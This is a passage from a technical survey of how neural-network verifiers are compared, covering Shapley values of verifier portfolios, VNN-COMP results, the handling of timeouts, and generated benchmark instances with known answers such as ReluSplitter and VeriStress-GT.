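To measure what each verifier adds to the others, König and colleagues treat the verifiers as a portfolio, a group that runs in parallel on every instance. The portfolio solves an instance if any member does. Let s(V) be the number of instances that a set of verifiers V solves together. The marginal contribution of a verifier v is what the set loses when v is removed:

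MC(v) = s(V) − s(V without v).

This is the number of instances that only v can solve. It can be misleading when two verifiers are very similar, because they solve almost the same instances and so both get a value near zero, however good they are.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, deals with this problem. Suppose the verifiers join the portfolio one at a time, and each gets credit for the instances that no earlier member had solved. The Shapley value of v is its average credit over all possible orders of joining. With n verifiers there are n! orders, so

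φ(v) = (1/n!) × the sum, over all orders, of [s(v and everyone before it) − s(everyone before it)].

The verifier that solves the most instances can add the least to a portfolio. For example, suppose that out of eight instances, verifier A solves 1 to 6, B solves 1, 2, 3 and 7, and C solves 4, 5, 6 and 8. Together they solve all eight. B and C still solve all eight without A, so A's marginal contribution is 0. Removing B loses instance 7 and removing C loses instance 8, so B and C each have a marginal contribution of 1.

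The Shapley values follow from the six possible orders:

| Order of joining | Credit for A | Credit for B | Credit for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| C, A, B | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A shortcut is to give each solved instance one point and split it equally among the verifiers that solve it, since each of them is equally likely to join first. Each of A's six instances is also solved by one other verifier, so A gets 6 × ½ = 3. B gets 3 × ½ for its shared instances and a full point for instance 7, or 2.5 in total. The values always add up to the number of instances the portfolio solves, which is eight here.

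Of the three GPU verifiers in the study, β-CROWN solved the most instances on the MNIST networks with ReLU (2,247), but its marginal contribution was 0, compared with 18 for MN-BaB and 8 for BaDNB. The Shapley values were 966 for β-CROWN, 903 for MN-BaB and 440 for BaDNB.

### How different are the solved instances?

König and colleagues found that any two verifiers in the same category each did better than the other on some instances. The size of the effect is easy to overestimate, because the main tables give each verifier's marginal contribution as a share of the sum of all marginal contributions. Neurify has the largest share among the CPU verifiers on MNIST, 0.25, which König and colleagues take to mean that it solved "a sizable fraction" of instances that the others could not solve. That share represents 26 of the 2,500 instances, because there were only 103 that exactly one of the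 five CPU verifiers could solve.

The differences on CIFAR-10 are larger. Neurify solved 119 instances that no other CPU verifier did, and BaDNB solved 250 that neither of the other GPU verifiers did. But most of BaDNB's lead comes from errors in the other two. β-CROWN ran out of time or memory on at most 20 CIFAR-10 instances and MN-BaB on at most 31, so both stopped with an error on at least 199 of the 250. Likewise, β-CROWN missed 61 MNIST instances that another GPU verifier solved, at least 59 of them because of errors.

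Running a second verifier still helps a user who downloads these programs and can't repair them. But this benefit is weak evidence that the algorithms themselves suit different problems, because a programmer might remove the difference between two verifiers by fixing a bug.

Marabou's results provide better evidence. Over all nine values of ε, it solved 9,457 of 22,500 MNIST instances with ReLU networks, far fewer than VeriNet's 15,800. But it was the only CPU verifier to solve 784 of these instances, compared with 411 for VeriNet. Marabou's share of the marginal contributions also rose steeply with ε. An unsupported network should cause an error at any ε, so errors are unlikely to explain this rise.

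König and colleagues also compared all eight verifiers at equal cost. They estimated that a GPU machine costs 46.9 times as much per hour as a comparable CPU machine, and reduced the GPU verifiers' time limit accordingly, to about 77 seconds. With this limit, β-CROWN solved only two fewer MNIST instances at ε = 0.012. Over all values of ε, Marabou still had the largest share of the marginal contributions on the MNIST ReLU networks, at 0.44.

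The Shapley values from this joint comparison look wrong. The published figure for nnenum on MNIST is 3%, but nnenum solved 1,754 instances and at most seven other verifiers solved each one, so it must get at least 219 points, or nearly 9% of the total.

Instances that only one verifier solved also call for caution because the answer may be wrong. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, notes that some verifiers did not return counterexamples by default, and that the study treated those instances as ones where the property holds. A wrong answer could therefore count as a solved instance, and it would raise the verifier's marginal contribution if every other verifier failed on that instance.

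### What a portfolio gains

If verifiers solve different instances, running two of them for half an hour each may be better than running one for an hour. König and colleagues tried this with the two CPU verifiers that had the highest Shapley values on each set of ReLU networks. On MNIST, VeriNet and nnenum together solved 1,817 instances, 18 (1%) more than VeriNet alone with the full hour. On CIFAR-10, Neurify and VeriNet together solved 963, 48 (5%) more than Neurify alone. These gains may be slightly overstated, because König and colleagues chose each pair using the same instances on which they measured the gain.

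Combining verifiers does not help much either. The five CPU verifiers, given an hour each, together solved 1,913 MNIST instances, about 6% more than VeriNet alone, but used five times the computing time. The three GPU verifiers together solved about 3% more instances than the best of them on MNIST and about 1% more on CIFAR-10.

An alternative that takes less computation is to use an instance's features to predict which verifier will do best, and to run only that one. Researchers in other fields do this successfully, but König and colleagues knew of no work on which features to use for neural-network verification.

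### The 2022 competition results

König and colleagues then applied the same measures to the results of VNN-COMP 2022, for which the teams had prepared their verifiers. Their main example is nnenum and PeregriNN, two CPU verifiers. On fully connected networks, nnenum solved 411 instances and PeregriNN solved 397, and König and colleagues write that each solved many that the other did not.

König and colleagues' own numbers limit how large "many" could be. The Shapley values of the seven CPU verifiers in this category add up to about 434, which is roughly the number of instances the seven solved together. PeregriNN can therefore have solved at most about 23 instances that nnenum missed, and nnenum at most about 37 that PeregriNN missed. Other CPU verifiers solved nearly all of these, since the marginal contribution was 1 for nnenum and 2 for PeregriNN. Both fell to 0 when they added the GPU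 verifiers, including β-CROWN, which solved 448 instances in this category.

Among the GPU verifiers, β-CROWN dominated. Neither MN-BaB nor VeriNet, which ran on a GPU in the competition, had a marginal contribution above 0 in any category. König and colleagues think the contrast with their results most likely comes from their larger and more varied set of networks. Their error counts suggest another explanation, that competition teams fix errors before the final run. Both may be true, and rerunning the 79 networks with repaired verifiers would help separate the two explanations.

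But β-CROWN, which won the competition, did not make every other verifier redundant. On convolutional and residual networks (residual networks have connections that skip layers), Marabou solved 122 instances and β-CROWN solved 312. However, Marabou was the only verifier to solve 36 of its instances, while β-CROWN was the only one to solve 15 of its. Dropping Marabou from the portfolio would therefore have lost more solved instances in this category than dropping β-CROWN.

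### Does one verifier dominate now?

The 2026 totals leave less for other verifiers to add. In the results of Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN left only 209 instances of the regular track unsolved, so the other 12 verifiers together can add at most 6.6% to the number it solved. The totals also imply that α,β-CROWN and the runner-up, Vibecheck, solved at least 2,899 of the same instances.

If ACT's unconfirmed proofs on the vision transformers are right, ACT alone would add the 77 instances that α,β-CROWN missed there, and a portfolio of all 13 verifiers would solve at least 2.4% and at most 6.6% more instances than α,β-CROWN. The gains in the older study were in about the same range, although the best verifier now solves a much larger share of the instances.

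These limits apply only to the verifiers that took part. Marabou, the strongest complement to β-CROWN in 2022, did not enter in 2026, nor did VeriNet, MN-BaB or BaDNB. Of the eight verifiers in the study by König and colleagues, only nnenum and the successor to β-CROWN were still competing.

Support for different networks seems to have improved. Seven of the 13 teams report that they entered every benchmark in the regular track. But a team can enter a benchmark without solving any of it, and NNV, one of the seven, has results on only 19 of the 24. The teams also supplied their own settings, so the 2026 results do not show how well the verifiers perform with default settings. NeuralSAT may be an exception, because its developers say that it needs no tuning and that they ran it on the competition benchmarks without any. It solved about five sixths as many instances as α,β-CROWN.

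## Time limits and the certified-training benchmark

The number of instances a verifier solves depends on the time limit, which is often set by dividing a benchmark's total time by its number of instances. VNN-COMP allows six hours per benchmark, so in 2026 each of ACAS Xu's 186 instances got 116 seconds. The CORA team gave its image classifiers about 30 seconds per instance to encourage fast verification. Changing the limit can also change which of two verifiers looks better.

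### What a timeout tells

A timeout gives only a lower bound on the solving time, so statisticians call such data censored. A verifier that hits a limit of 116 seconds might need two minutes or a month to solve the instance, or it might never solve it.

ACAS Xu shows that a timeout is weak evidence that a problem is hard. Ladner and colleagues note that the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and that some runs did not finish. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 instances within the limit.

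Timeouts cause trouble as soon as someone wants an average time. Take 100 instances and two verifiers. A solves 60 of them in 5 seconds each, and B solves 80 in 60 seconds each. Neither would solve any of the others within 1,000 seconds. If each timeout counts as the full time limit T, the mean times in seconds are

A: (60 × 5 + 40T)/100 = 3 + 0.4T

B: (80 × 60 + 20T)/100 = 48 + 0.2T, provided T is at least 60.

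| Time limit (s) | Mean time of A (s) | Mean time of B (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 43 | 68 |
| 225 | 93 | 93 |
| 1,000 | 403 | 248 |

A looks much faster than B with a 100-second limit, but much slower with a 1,000-second limit. Each verifier solves the same instances under both limits. The only difference is the time recorded for each unsolved instance, and with the 1,000-second limit those times make up 99% of A's total.

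Leaving timeouts out of the average is no better. A then averages 5 seconds and B averages 60 at any time limit above 60 seconds, and B's 20 extra instances don't count in its favor. If A's developers improved it to solve ten more instances in 50 seconds each, its average would rise from 5 to 11 seconds, so the improved version would look slower.

### Penalised averages

A penalised average makes the cost of a failure explicit. It counts each unsolved instance as k times the limit:

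penalised average = (total time on solved instances + k × T × number unsolved) / number of instances.

The table above uses k = 1. König and colleagues also used k = 1 for the average times in their independent comparison, counting each failure as a full hour. Researchers who compare solvers in other fields often use k = 10. In the example, only the product of k and T matters, so a limit of 100 seconds with k = 10 gives the same averages as a limit of 1,000 seconds with k = 1, which are 403 seconds for A and 248 for B. With a limit of 100 seconds, A has the better average when k is below 2.25, and B does when k is above it.

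The right value of k depends on how bad a failure is for the user, which cannot be determined from running times. For an engineer who needs a proof before an aircraft component can go into service, a failure may be far worse than a long wait. With a very large k, the ranking depends on the number of solved instances, and speed only breaks ties. VNN-COMP has ignored speed altogether since it dropped its speed bonus.

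The penalty has to apply to every unsolved instance, not only timeouts. Otherwise a verifier could lower its mean time by giving up early. If A returned "unknown" after 5 seconds on each of its 40 hard instances, and those runs counted as 5 seconds each, its mean would be 5 seconds at any time limit, even though it would solve no more instances.

### Cactus plots

A cactus plot shows how many instances a verifier solves within each time limit, up to the one used, so nobody has to choose a penalty. Bunel and colleagues drew such curves with the share of properties solved on the vertical axis and the time budget on the horizontal axis, so a higher curve means that the verifier solves more properties in the same time. Many papers swap the axes, in which case the better curve is lower and reaches further to the right.

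In the example, A's curve jumps to 60 instances at 5 seconds and stays flat. B's curve stays at zero until 60 seconds and then jumps to 80. A therefore solves more instances at any limit from 5 seconds to just under 60, and B solves more at any limit of 60 seconds or longer. The averages switched order only at 225 seconds because they also depend on solving time, and A is faster on the instances it solves.

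A cactus plot doesn't show which instances a verifier solved. Two verifiers with identical curves might have solved exactly the same instances or none in common, so the plot can't replace the measures of marginal contribution in the comparison by König and colleagues. The curve also ends at the time limit, so a flat stretch before that point suggests, but doesn't prove, that more time would help little.

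Reading off the result for a shorter time limit is safer, but it assumes that the verifier would have run the same way under that limit. This may not hold in VNN-COMP, because the organisers give each verifier the time limit along with the network and the property. A verifier with a 20-second limit may skip a slow method that it would try with ten minutes.

*FocusBranch* (2026) presents a verifier for attacks that change only a few pixels, and tests it with a limit of 30 minutes per instance for most networks, whereas earlier work allowed five hours. For one network, the machine could not run a competing verifier in the required configuration, so the comparison uses that verifier's published results and counts every instance that took longer than 30 minutes as a timeout. It omits mean times because the machines differed.

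Shortening the limit after the fact like this is legitimate in principle, since a run that took 40 minutes would not have finished in 30. But solved counts also depend on the machine, and on a faster one the same run might have taken 25 minutes and counted as solved. The limit can't be lengthened after the fact, because a timeout at 30 minutes doesn't show whether the run would have finished in five hours.

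### Start-up time

Before working on an instance, a verifier may have to load large libraries and prepare a GPU. VNN-COMP's organisers run each verifier on trivial networks, treat the shortest time as its start-up time, and adjust its time limits to allow for it. In 2026, start-up times ranged from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 10.9 seconds for ACT. α,β-CROWN took 5.6 seconds.

The correction matters most when limits are short. Without it, ACT would lose more than half of the 20-second limit on each safeNLP instance, but only 3% of a six-minute limit.

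The running times that Ladner and colleagues report appear to exclude start-up time already. α,β-CROWN's time on one instance of the cersyve benchmark is 0.17 seconds, far less than the program needs to start. A lead of a tenth of a second means very little, since start-up time probably varies by more than that between runs.

Some overhead remains in the results, because a large network takes longer to load than a trivial one. Excluding start-up time is also debatable. Someone checking a single property has to wait for the verifier to start, while someone checking thousands could start it once and keep it running. The organisers' ideas for future contests include a batch-processing mode, which would presumably remove most of the problem.

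### Six networks and 2,994 timeouts

The Challenging Certified Training benchmark, new in 2026, began with verification runs that timed out. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University used certified training to produce six image classifiers. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 timed out.

The usual measure of success in certified training is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and a verifier proves robust. Images on which the verifier times out count as unproven. The last column adds these images to the certified accuracy, which gives the value it would reach if all of them were robust.

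| Images and ε | Network | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 66.04% | 658 (6.58%) | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 60.28% | 1,433 (14.33%) | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 35.49% | 134 (1.34%) | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 34.60% | 132 (1.32%) | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 27.81% | 236 (2.36%) | 30.17% |
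| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 28.35% | 401 (4.01%) | 32.36% |

On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, the ordinary network appears almost six percentage points more robust than the wide one, but the wide network has more than twice as many timeouts. If the property holds in the same share of the timeouts on both networks, and that share exceeds about 74%, the wide network is more robust. The ranges also overlap for the other two pairs, so we cannot tell from the proofs which network is more robust on these test images in any of the three comparisons.

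The table also supports Kaulen's argument for the benchmark, that verification has become a bottleneck for certified training. Better training is of little practical use if nobody can prove the resulting guarantees with a reasonable amount of computing. The timeouts alone took 2,994,000 seconds, or nearly 35 days of running time, without producing a result.

### Choosing problems by one verifier's running time

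To build the benchmark, Kaulen sorted the instances of each network by how long α,β-CROWN had taken in its standard configuration. He then sampled ten instances per network:

| α,β-CROWN's time in the selection runs | Instances per network | Instances in total |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 s | 2 | 12 |
| 10 to 100 s | 2 | 12 |
| 100 to 1,000 s | 3 | 18 |
| Timeout at 1,000 s | 3 | 18 |

Timeouts make up 5% of the 60,000 runs but 30% of the benchmark. The benchmark includes three timeouts from each network, whether that network had 132 or 1,433. The share of the benchmark that a verifier solves is therefore not an estimate of its success rate on the full test sets.

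Earlier work also graded problems by one program's running time. *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019), for example, sorted its problems into easy, medium and hard by how long BaBSR, an earlier branch-and-bound verifier, took to solve them.

This kind of selection can put the verifier that supplies the running times at a disadvantage. For example, two equally good verifiers, C and D, might each solve 95% of a large test set and fail on unrelated instances. If 30% of a benchmark's instances are C's failures and the rest are its successes, C solves 70% of the benchmark. D still solves about 95%, because C's failures are no harder for D than any other instance. A reader would conclude that D is far better. If C and D failed on exactly the same instances, both would solve 70% and the comparison would be fair.

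So the size of the handicap depends on how far verifiers agree about which instances are hard. The 2026 results give an idea of this:

| Verifier | Proofs | Counterexamples | Solved, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 27 | 11 | 38 |
| Vibecheck | 22 | 11 | 33 |
| NeuralSAT | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| PyRAT | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| n2v | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| NNV | 0 | 3 | 3 |

α,β-CROWN came first despite the handicap. According to the running times that Ladner and colleagues publish for each instance, no verifier solved 21 of the 60, and α,β-CROWN missed only one that another verifier solved. That was a violation, for which Vibecheck found a counterexample in 4.2 seconds.

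This agreement doesn't prove that the 21 unsolved instances are hard for every method. Like α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck combines branch and bound with CROWN-style bounds, so it may fail for the same reasons.

The selection also helped α,β-CROWN in one respect, because the other 42 instances were all ones it had already solved within 1,000 seconds. The selection did not guarantee that any other verifier could solve them.

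Ladner and colleagues do not label the instances by difficulty, but the running times suggest that each network's ten instances are ordered from easy to hard, with the three timeouts last. If so, the contest verifiers solved only three of the 18 selection timeouts, all of them violations. Vibecheck found all three counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found two. On the other 42 instances, α,β-CROWN led Vibecheck by 36 to 30. The selection therefore seems to have worked against α,β-CROWN on the timeouts, as one would expect, but only by one instance.

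SuperSimple found the same two counterexamples as α,β-CROWN in about 31 and 10 seconds, without branch and bound or a GPU. If the reading of the order is right, α,β-CROWN's standard configuration had run for 1,000 seconds on each of these instances without an answer. In the contest, α,β-CROWN needed 12 and 29 seconds, probably because its team had tuned the settings. Some of the "hard" instances may therefore have been hard only for α,β-CROWN's standard configuration.

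The contest's shorter time limits affected the result more clearly. The contest allowed six hours for 60 instances, an average of 360 seconds each, compared with 1,000 in the selection runs. The limits must have varied between instances, because α,β-CROWN completed one proof after 518 seconds and NeuralSAT completed another after 531. α,β-CROWN failed on 22 instances. At most 18 of these can have timed out in the selection runs, so it had solved at least four of them before. The order of the instances suggests that the number is six. The most likely reason it failed on them in the contest is lack of time, although the hardware and settings may also have differed.

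With more time, verifiers mainly completed more proofs. For each of the 12 instances with a known counterexample, at least one verifier found one in under nine seconds. With a limit of 100 seconds, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck would each have lost at least five proofs and no counterexamples. A short limit therefore favours verifiers that are good at finding counterexamples. SuperSimple would still have solved 11 instances on this benchmark with a limit of 32 seconds.

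### Stopping hopeless runs early

If most of the computing time goes into runs that end in a timeout, it makes sense to give up on them sooner. The crudest way is to lower the time limit. In the example with 100 instances, A takes 5 seconds on each instance it solves, so cutting the limit from 1,000 seconds to 10 would reduce its total time from 40,300 seconds to 700 without losing any solved instances. But B would lose all 80 of its solved instances, so a useful rule has to distinguish slow runs that will succeed from those that won't.

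In *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025) defined features that describe an instance under branch and bound, and used them to build models that predict running times and, more specifically, timeouts. When a model predicts that a run will time out, the procedure stops it early and saves the remaining time.

The method reduced total running time by 64% on average, compared with letting every run finish or time out. Kaulen and colleagues describe the number of instances certified as "comparable". If the method stopped few runs that would have succeeded, timeouts must have accounted for roughly two thirds of the original running time or more.

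A wrong prediction can lose a solved instance, but it can't produce a wrong answer, because a stopped run returns neither "holds" nor "violated". The loss may still matter for certified training, where each missing proof lowers the network's certified accuracy. Most of the lost proofs would be slow ones, since an instance that takes two seconds finishes before the model has much data to predict from. Two networks could then differ in certified accuracy partly because the model stopped runs early more often on one of them, even if the totals were "comparable".

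Whether stopping early is worthwhile depends on the user. A researcher evaluating a new training method on 10,000 images can probably accept a few missing proofs to get results in a third of the time. Someone who needs a guarantee for one particular network would rather let the run continue. A team in VNN-COMP has no reason to stop early, because it gets no points for time saved on one instance and can't use that time on the next.

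## Problems built to be hard in known ways

The certified-training benchmark selects instances by running time, but a timeout shows only that an instance was too hard for one verifier, not what made it hard. Some researchers instead choose a cause of difficulty first and build networks in which they can increase it step by step.

### Why size is a poor guide

Size is the easiest thing to increase. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) tried parameter count as a measure of difficulty but dropped it because it does not separate easy large networks from hard small ones.

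The test problems include both easy and hard instances. In one set, the first neurons map the whole permitted region to a single point. They compute t + ReLU(α − x) + ReLU(x − β), which equals t for every input x between α and β because both ReLU terms are zero there. The rest of the network then receives the same values everywhere in the region, so its output is constant there, even if it has another 50 layers. α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT and PyRAT each proved all five of these instances, in under six seconds on average. Another set uses networks with two hidden layers of at most 100 neurons each, and no verifier proved all 31 of its instances within ten minutes each.

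Troxell and colleagues also varied one property at a time in networks whose neurons raise their input to a power d instead of applying ReLU. α,β-CROWN's average time stayed between six and just over nine seconds when the hidden layer grew from 50 to 500 neurons and when the input grew from 50 to 300 dimensions. It timed out on three of five instances when d rose from 10 to 22, and on four of five when the gap between the region and a known point on the decision boundary shrank from 0.005 to 0.0001.

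In ReLU networks, the number of unstable neurons usually affects difficulty more than the total number of neurons because, as *Learning to Split* (2025) notes, a verifier does not need to branch on stable ones. Ten unstable neurons among 10,000 stable ones allow at most 1,024 combinations of active and inactive states, while a network of 100 neurons, all unstable, allows up to about 10^30.

GDVB, an early generator published by Dong Xu and colleagues in 2020, produces varied benchmarks by altering an existing problem. Li and Nguyen (2025), in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, explain that it does this by training new networks to imitate the original. This takes training data and a lot of computing, and it often leaves the correct answer unknown because the new network does not compute exactly the same function.

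### Making a stable neuron unstable

ReluSplitter, Li and Nguyen's generator, needs no training. It rewrites a network so that some stable neurons become unstable, without changing the function it computes.

Take a neuron that computes ReLU(z), where z = x₁ + x₂ + 1, x₁ lies between 1 and 4, and x₂ lies between 1 and 2. Then z lies between 3 and 7, so the neuron is always on. ReluSplitter picks a number inside that range, say 4.5, and replaces the neuron with three:

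a = ReLU(z − 4.5)

b = ReLU(4.5 − z)

m = ReLU(a − b + 4.5)

If z is 6, then a is 1.5, b is 0 and m is 6. If z is 4, then a is 0, b is 0.5 and m is 4. a − b always equals z − 4.5, so m equals the old neuron's output. But a's input now ranges from −1.5 to 2.5 and b's from −2.5 to 1.5, so both are unstable.

In Li and Nguyen's example, the layer has two other neurons, both already unstable, so a and b raise the number of on/off combinations from 4 to 16. Eight of these hardly matter, because a and b can never both be on and are both off only at z = 4.5. A verifier that does not detect this link may still spend time on those eight.

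The rewriting also loosens linear bounds, which are exact for a neuron that is always on. With the straight-line bounds on a and b, lines parallel to z guarantee only that m is within about 0.94 of z. Interval bounds do not loosen, because a is between 0 and 2.5 and b is between 0 and 1.5, which again puts m between 3 and 7.

The full method multiplies the inputs of a and b by random scale factors, which m then divides out. An extra layer holds m, and the other neurons' values pass through this layer unchanged. In a convolutional layer, many neurons share one filter and one bias, so ReluSplitter searches for the single offset that makes as many of them unstable as possible.

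Each rewritten instance has the same correct answer as the original, apart from possible rounding effects. If a verifier returned "holds" on one and "violated" on the other, one answer would be wrong, even if nobody knew which. Li and Nguyen found no such contradictions, but nnenum crashed on some rewritten instances after solving the originals.

### How much slower verifiers became

Li and Nguyen started from instances that verifiers could solve within a minute or two. For each one they made a ReluSplitter version and a control version, which has the same number of extra neurons but no extra instability. The new versions had three times the original time limit. The table gives running times relative to the original, so 2 means twice as long. (Li and Nguyen subtract 1 from these ratios and call the result the slowdown.)

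| Benchmark (instances) | Verifier | Control, mean | ReluSplitter, mean | ReluSplitter, median | ReluSplitter, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (156) | α,β-CROWN | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.5 |
| | Marabou | 1.25 | 2.84 | 1.42 | 56.6 |
| | NeuralSAT | 1.13 | 1.85 | 1.19 | 6.7 |
| | nnenum | 1.10 | 1.41 | 1.15 | 4.9 |
| MNIST, fully connected (41) | α,β-CROWN | 1.07 | 12.61 | 1.10 | 149.8 |
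| | Marabou | 0.77 | 6.59 | 1.72 | 20.0 |
| | NeuralSAT | 1.11 | 6.39 | 1.29 | 66.2 |
| | nnenum | 1.58 | 7.49 | 4.73 | 54.7 |
| Oval21, convolutional (86) | α,β-CROWN | 1.12 | 2.99 | 1.87 | 26.2 |
| | NeuralSAT | 1.11 | 9.83 | 2.63 | 45.5 |
| SRI ResNet, residual (67) | α,β-CROWN | 4.05 | 7.23 | 1.06 | 186.2 |
| | NeuralSAT | 1.07 | 4.94 | 1.88 | 79.4 |

The control versions are the best evidence that instability matters more than size. On the MNIST networks, the extra neurons alone barely changed the mean ratio for α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, and Marabou got faster. With instability added, the mean ratio was more than six for every verifier.

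The medians are much lower than the means, so a minority of instances account for most of the effect. Many of the originals were trivial, and a verifier that spends most of a short run loading libraries will hardly slow down. Verifiers tended to slow down more when the original was harder.

The ratios are a poor basis for ranking verifiers, because the time limit caps them. With a 360-second limit, the ratio can reach 180 for an image instance that originally took two seconds, but only six for one that took a minute. Marabou timed out on 13 of the 41 rewritten MNIST instances and α,β-CROWN on three, yet Marabou has the lower mean ratio. nnenum timed out on one and NeuralSAT solved all 41. Raising the limit to 20 minutes did not help much on the convolutional and residual networks. Of 55 rewritten instances on which α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT had timed out, only seven became solvable.

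One exception is that on some SRI ResNet instances, α,β-CROWN timed out on the control version but quickly solved both the original and the ReluSplitter version. Extra neurons can therefore slow a verifier down for reasons other than instability. Li and Nguyen do not explain what those reasons are.

ReluSplitter also has its own benchmark in VNN-COMP. Kaulen and colleagues describe it as a mix of original instances from ACAS Xu and three image benchmarks, along with rewritten versions of those instances. In the 2026 results of Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN got the top score on this benchmark. On every benchmark that year, the top-scoring tool solved at least 63% of the instances.

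The competition score doesn't isolate the effect of instability, because it combines original and rewritten instances, and the rewritten ones again get three times the time limit. A verifier that solves an original instance can fail on the rewritten one only if rewriting more than triples its running time. In Li and Nguyen's experiments, the median running-time ratio was below three in 11 of the 12 rows.

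### Instances with a proof built in

ReluSplitter takes its answers from existing benchmarks, so the answer for a rewritten instance is known only if the original's is. VeriStress-GT, a generator by Troxell and colleagues, instead builds networks that are mathematically proven to be robust before any verifier runs. They used nine constructions to produce 225 instances.

One construction computes a network's exact radius, the distance from x₀ to the nearest input at which another class catches up. If x₀ belongs to class t, they solve, for every other class k,

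r_k = the smallest ‖x − x₀‖∞ for which N_k(x) ≥ N_t(x).

The exact radius r* is the smallest of these values, and the network is robust for any ε below r*. To find r_k, a mixed-integer solver needs each ReLU neuron as a set of linear constraints. For a neuron with input z between l and u, output v and a variable s that must be 0 or 1, the standard constraints are

v ≥ 0, v ≥ z, v ≤ u·s, v ≤ z − l(1 − s).

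With s = 1 they force v = z, and with s = 0 they force v = 0, so the encoding is exact.

For example, suppose that in the two-neuron network that computes |x|, the class changes once the output reaches 1. The nearest input to x₀ = 0.3 that changes the class is x = 1, so the exact radius r* is 0.7. If ε is 0.999 times r*, the largest possible output is 0.9993, and the verifier has to prove robustness with a margin of only 0.0007. Troxell and colleagues set ε to fractions of r* from a half to 0.999 and beyond.

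This method works only on networks small enough for the solver to handle, and finding the exact radius is at least as hard as checking one value of ε. The answer also depends on the solver's numerical accuracy, which matters most when ε is very close to r*.

The second construction needs no solver. It arranges neurons in pairs, with inputs

p = γ + w·(x − x₀) and q = γ − w·(x − x₀),

where w is a list of weights and γ is a positive number. The two inputs always add up to 2γ, so at least one of them is γ or more, and at least one of the two neurons is always on. The pair's score is the larger of the two outputs. The score of the correct class is the smallest score of any pair, and all other classes score 0. The correct class therefore wins by at least γ for every possible input.

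Each neuron can still be unstable by itself. With one input, x₀ = 0, w = 1, ε = 1 and γ = 0.1, both p and q range from −0.9 to 1.1. Interval bounds therefore allow both neurons to be off at once, so the lower bound is 0 and the proof fails. In general, both neurons are unstable when γ is smaller than ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

Linear bounds can prove the one-pair example without splitting. The larger output is at least the average of the two outputs, which is at least the average of p and q, and that average is 0.1. But the instances have up to 128 pairs, and the network needs more ReLU neurons to compute the smallest score. Bounds on those neurons can lose the precision that the one-pair proof needs.

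### What five verifiers solved

Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on the 225 instances, mostly with a 600-second limit, and on two older benchmarks with a 360-second limit. The last two rows show the older benchmarks.

| Set | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Marabou | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired neurons | 14 | 13 | 2 | 6 | 14 | 0 |
| Exact radius | 31 | 19 | 19 | 27 | 19 | 24 |
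| Worst case at a corner of the region | 22 | 19 | 12 | 19 | 19 | 0 |
| Paired convolutional filters | 46 | 36 | 34 | 35 | 36 | 31 |
| Region mapped to one point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Layers that shrink every change | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Two attention sets | 35 | 35 | 0 | 35 | 17 | 0 |
| Polynomial networks | 22 | 16 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 90 | 41 | 38 | 35 | 47 | 37 |
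| Oval21 | 30 | 15 | 20 | 18 | 8 | 3 |

The verifiers' results differed most on the paired neurons. PyRAT proved all 14 instances in 21 seconds on average, possibly because its zonotopes track how both neurons in a pair depend on the same input. NeuralSAT led on the exact-radius set, where PyRAT tied for last.

nnenum's zero on the paired neurons probably does not mean that its method failed. Troxell and colleagues give no running time for it there, which according to them indicates a network that the verifier does not support. Their counts for nnenum are not fully consistent, though. The individual sets add up to 105 solved instances, but their overall total is 102.

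Over all 225 instances, α,β-CROWN solved 193 and NeuralSAT 188. This ranking depends on how many instances each set contains. If the exact-radius set had been twice as large, with the same success rates, NeuralSAT would have led by 215 to 212. The 50 instances in the set whose layers shrink every change did not distinguish the verifiers.

The answers for the polynomial networks are less certain than the rest. Troxell and colleagues searched each region for a crossing of the decision boundary from 50 random starting points and kept the instance if they found none, which makes robustness likely but doesn't prove it.

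### False answers and a bug

Troxell and colleagues knew the correct answers, so they could count mistakes directly. Marabou wrongly returned "violated" on five instances, NeuralSAT on two and nnenum on one. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT made no such mistakes. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the wrong answers to numerical tolerances, for example when ε was 0.999 times the exact radius. A verifier that accepts a tiny breach of a constraint may then report a counterexample that does not exist.

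All 225 instances are meant to be robust, so they cannot reveal the more dangerous mistake, a false proof. A program that always returned "holds" would get a perfect score. *SoundnessBench* tests for false proofs with hidden counterexamples. VNN-COMP's SAT ReLU benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues describe, has known answers of both kinds. Its proposer, Edoardo Manino, translated 50 logic formulas that have a solution and 50 that have none into ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

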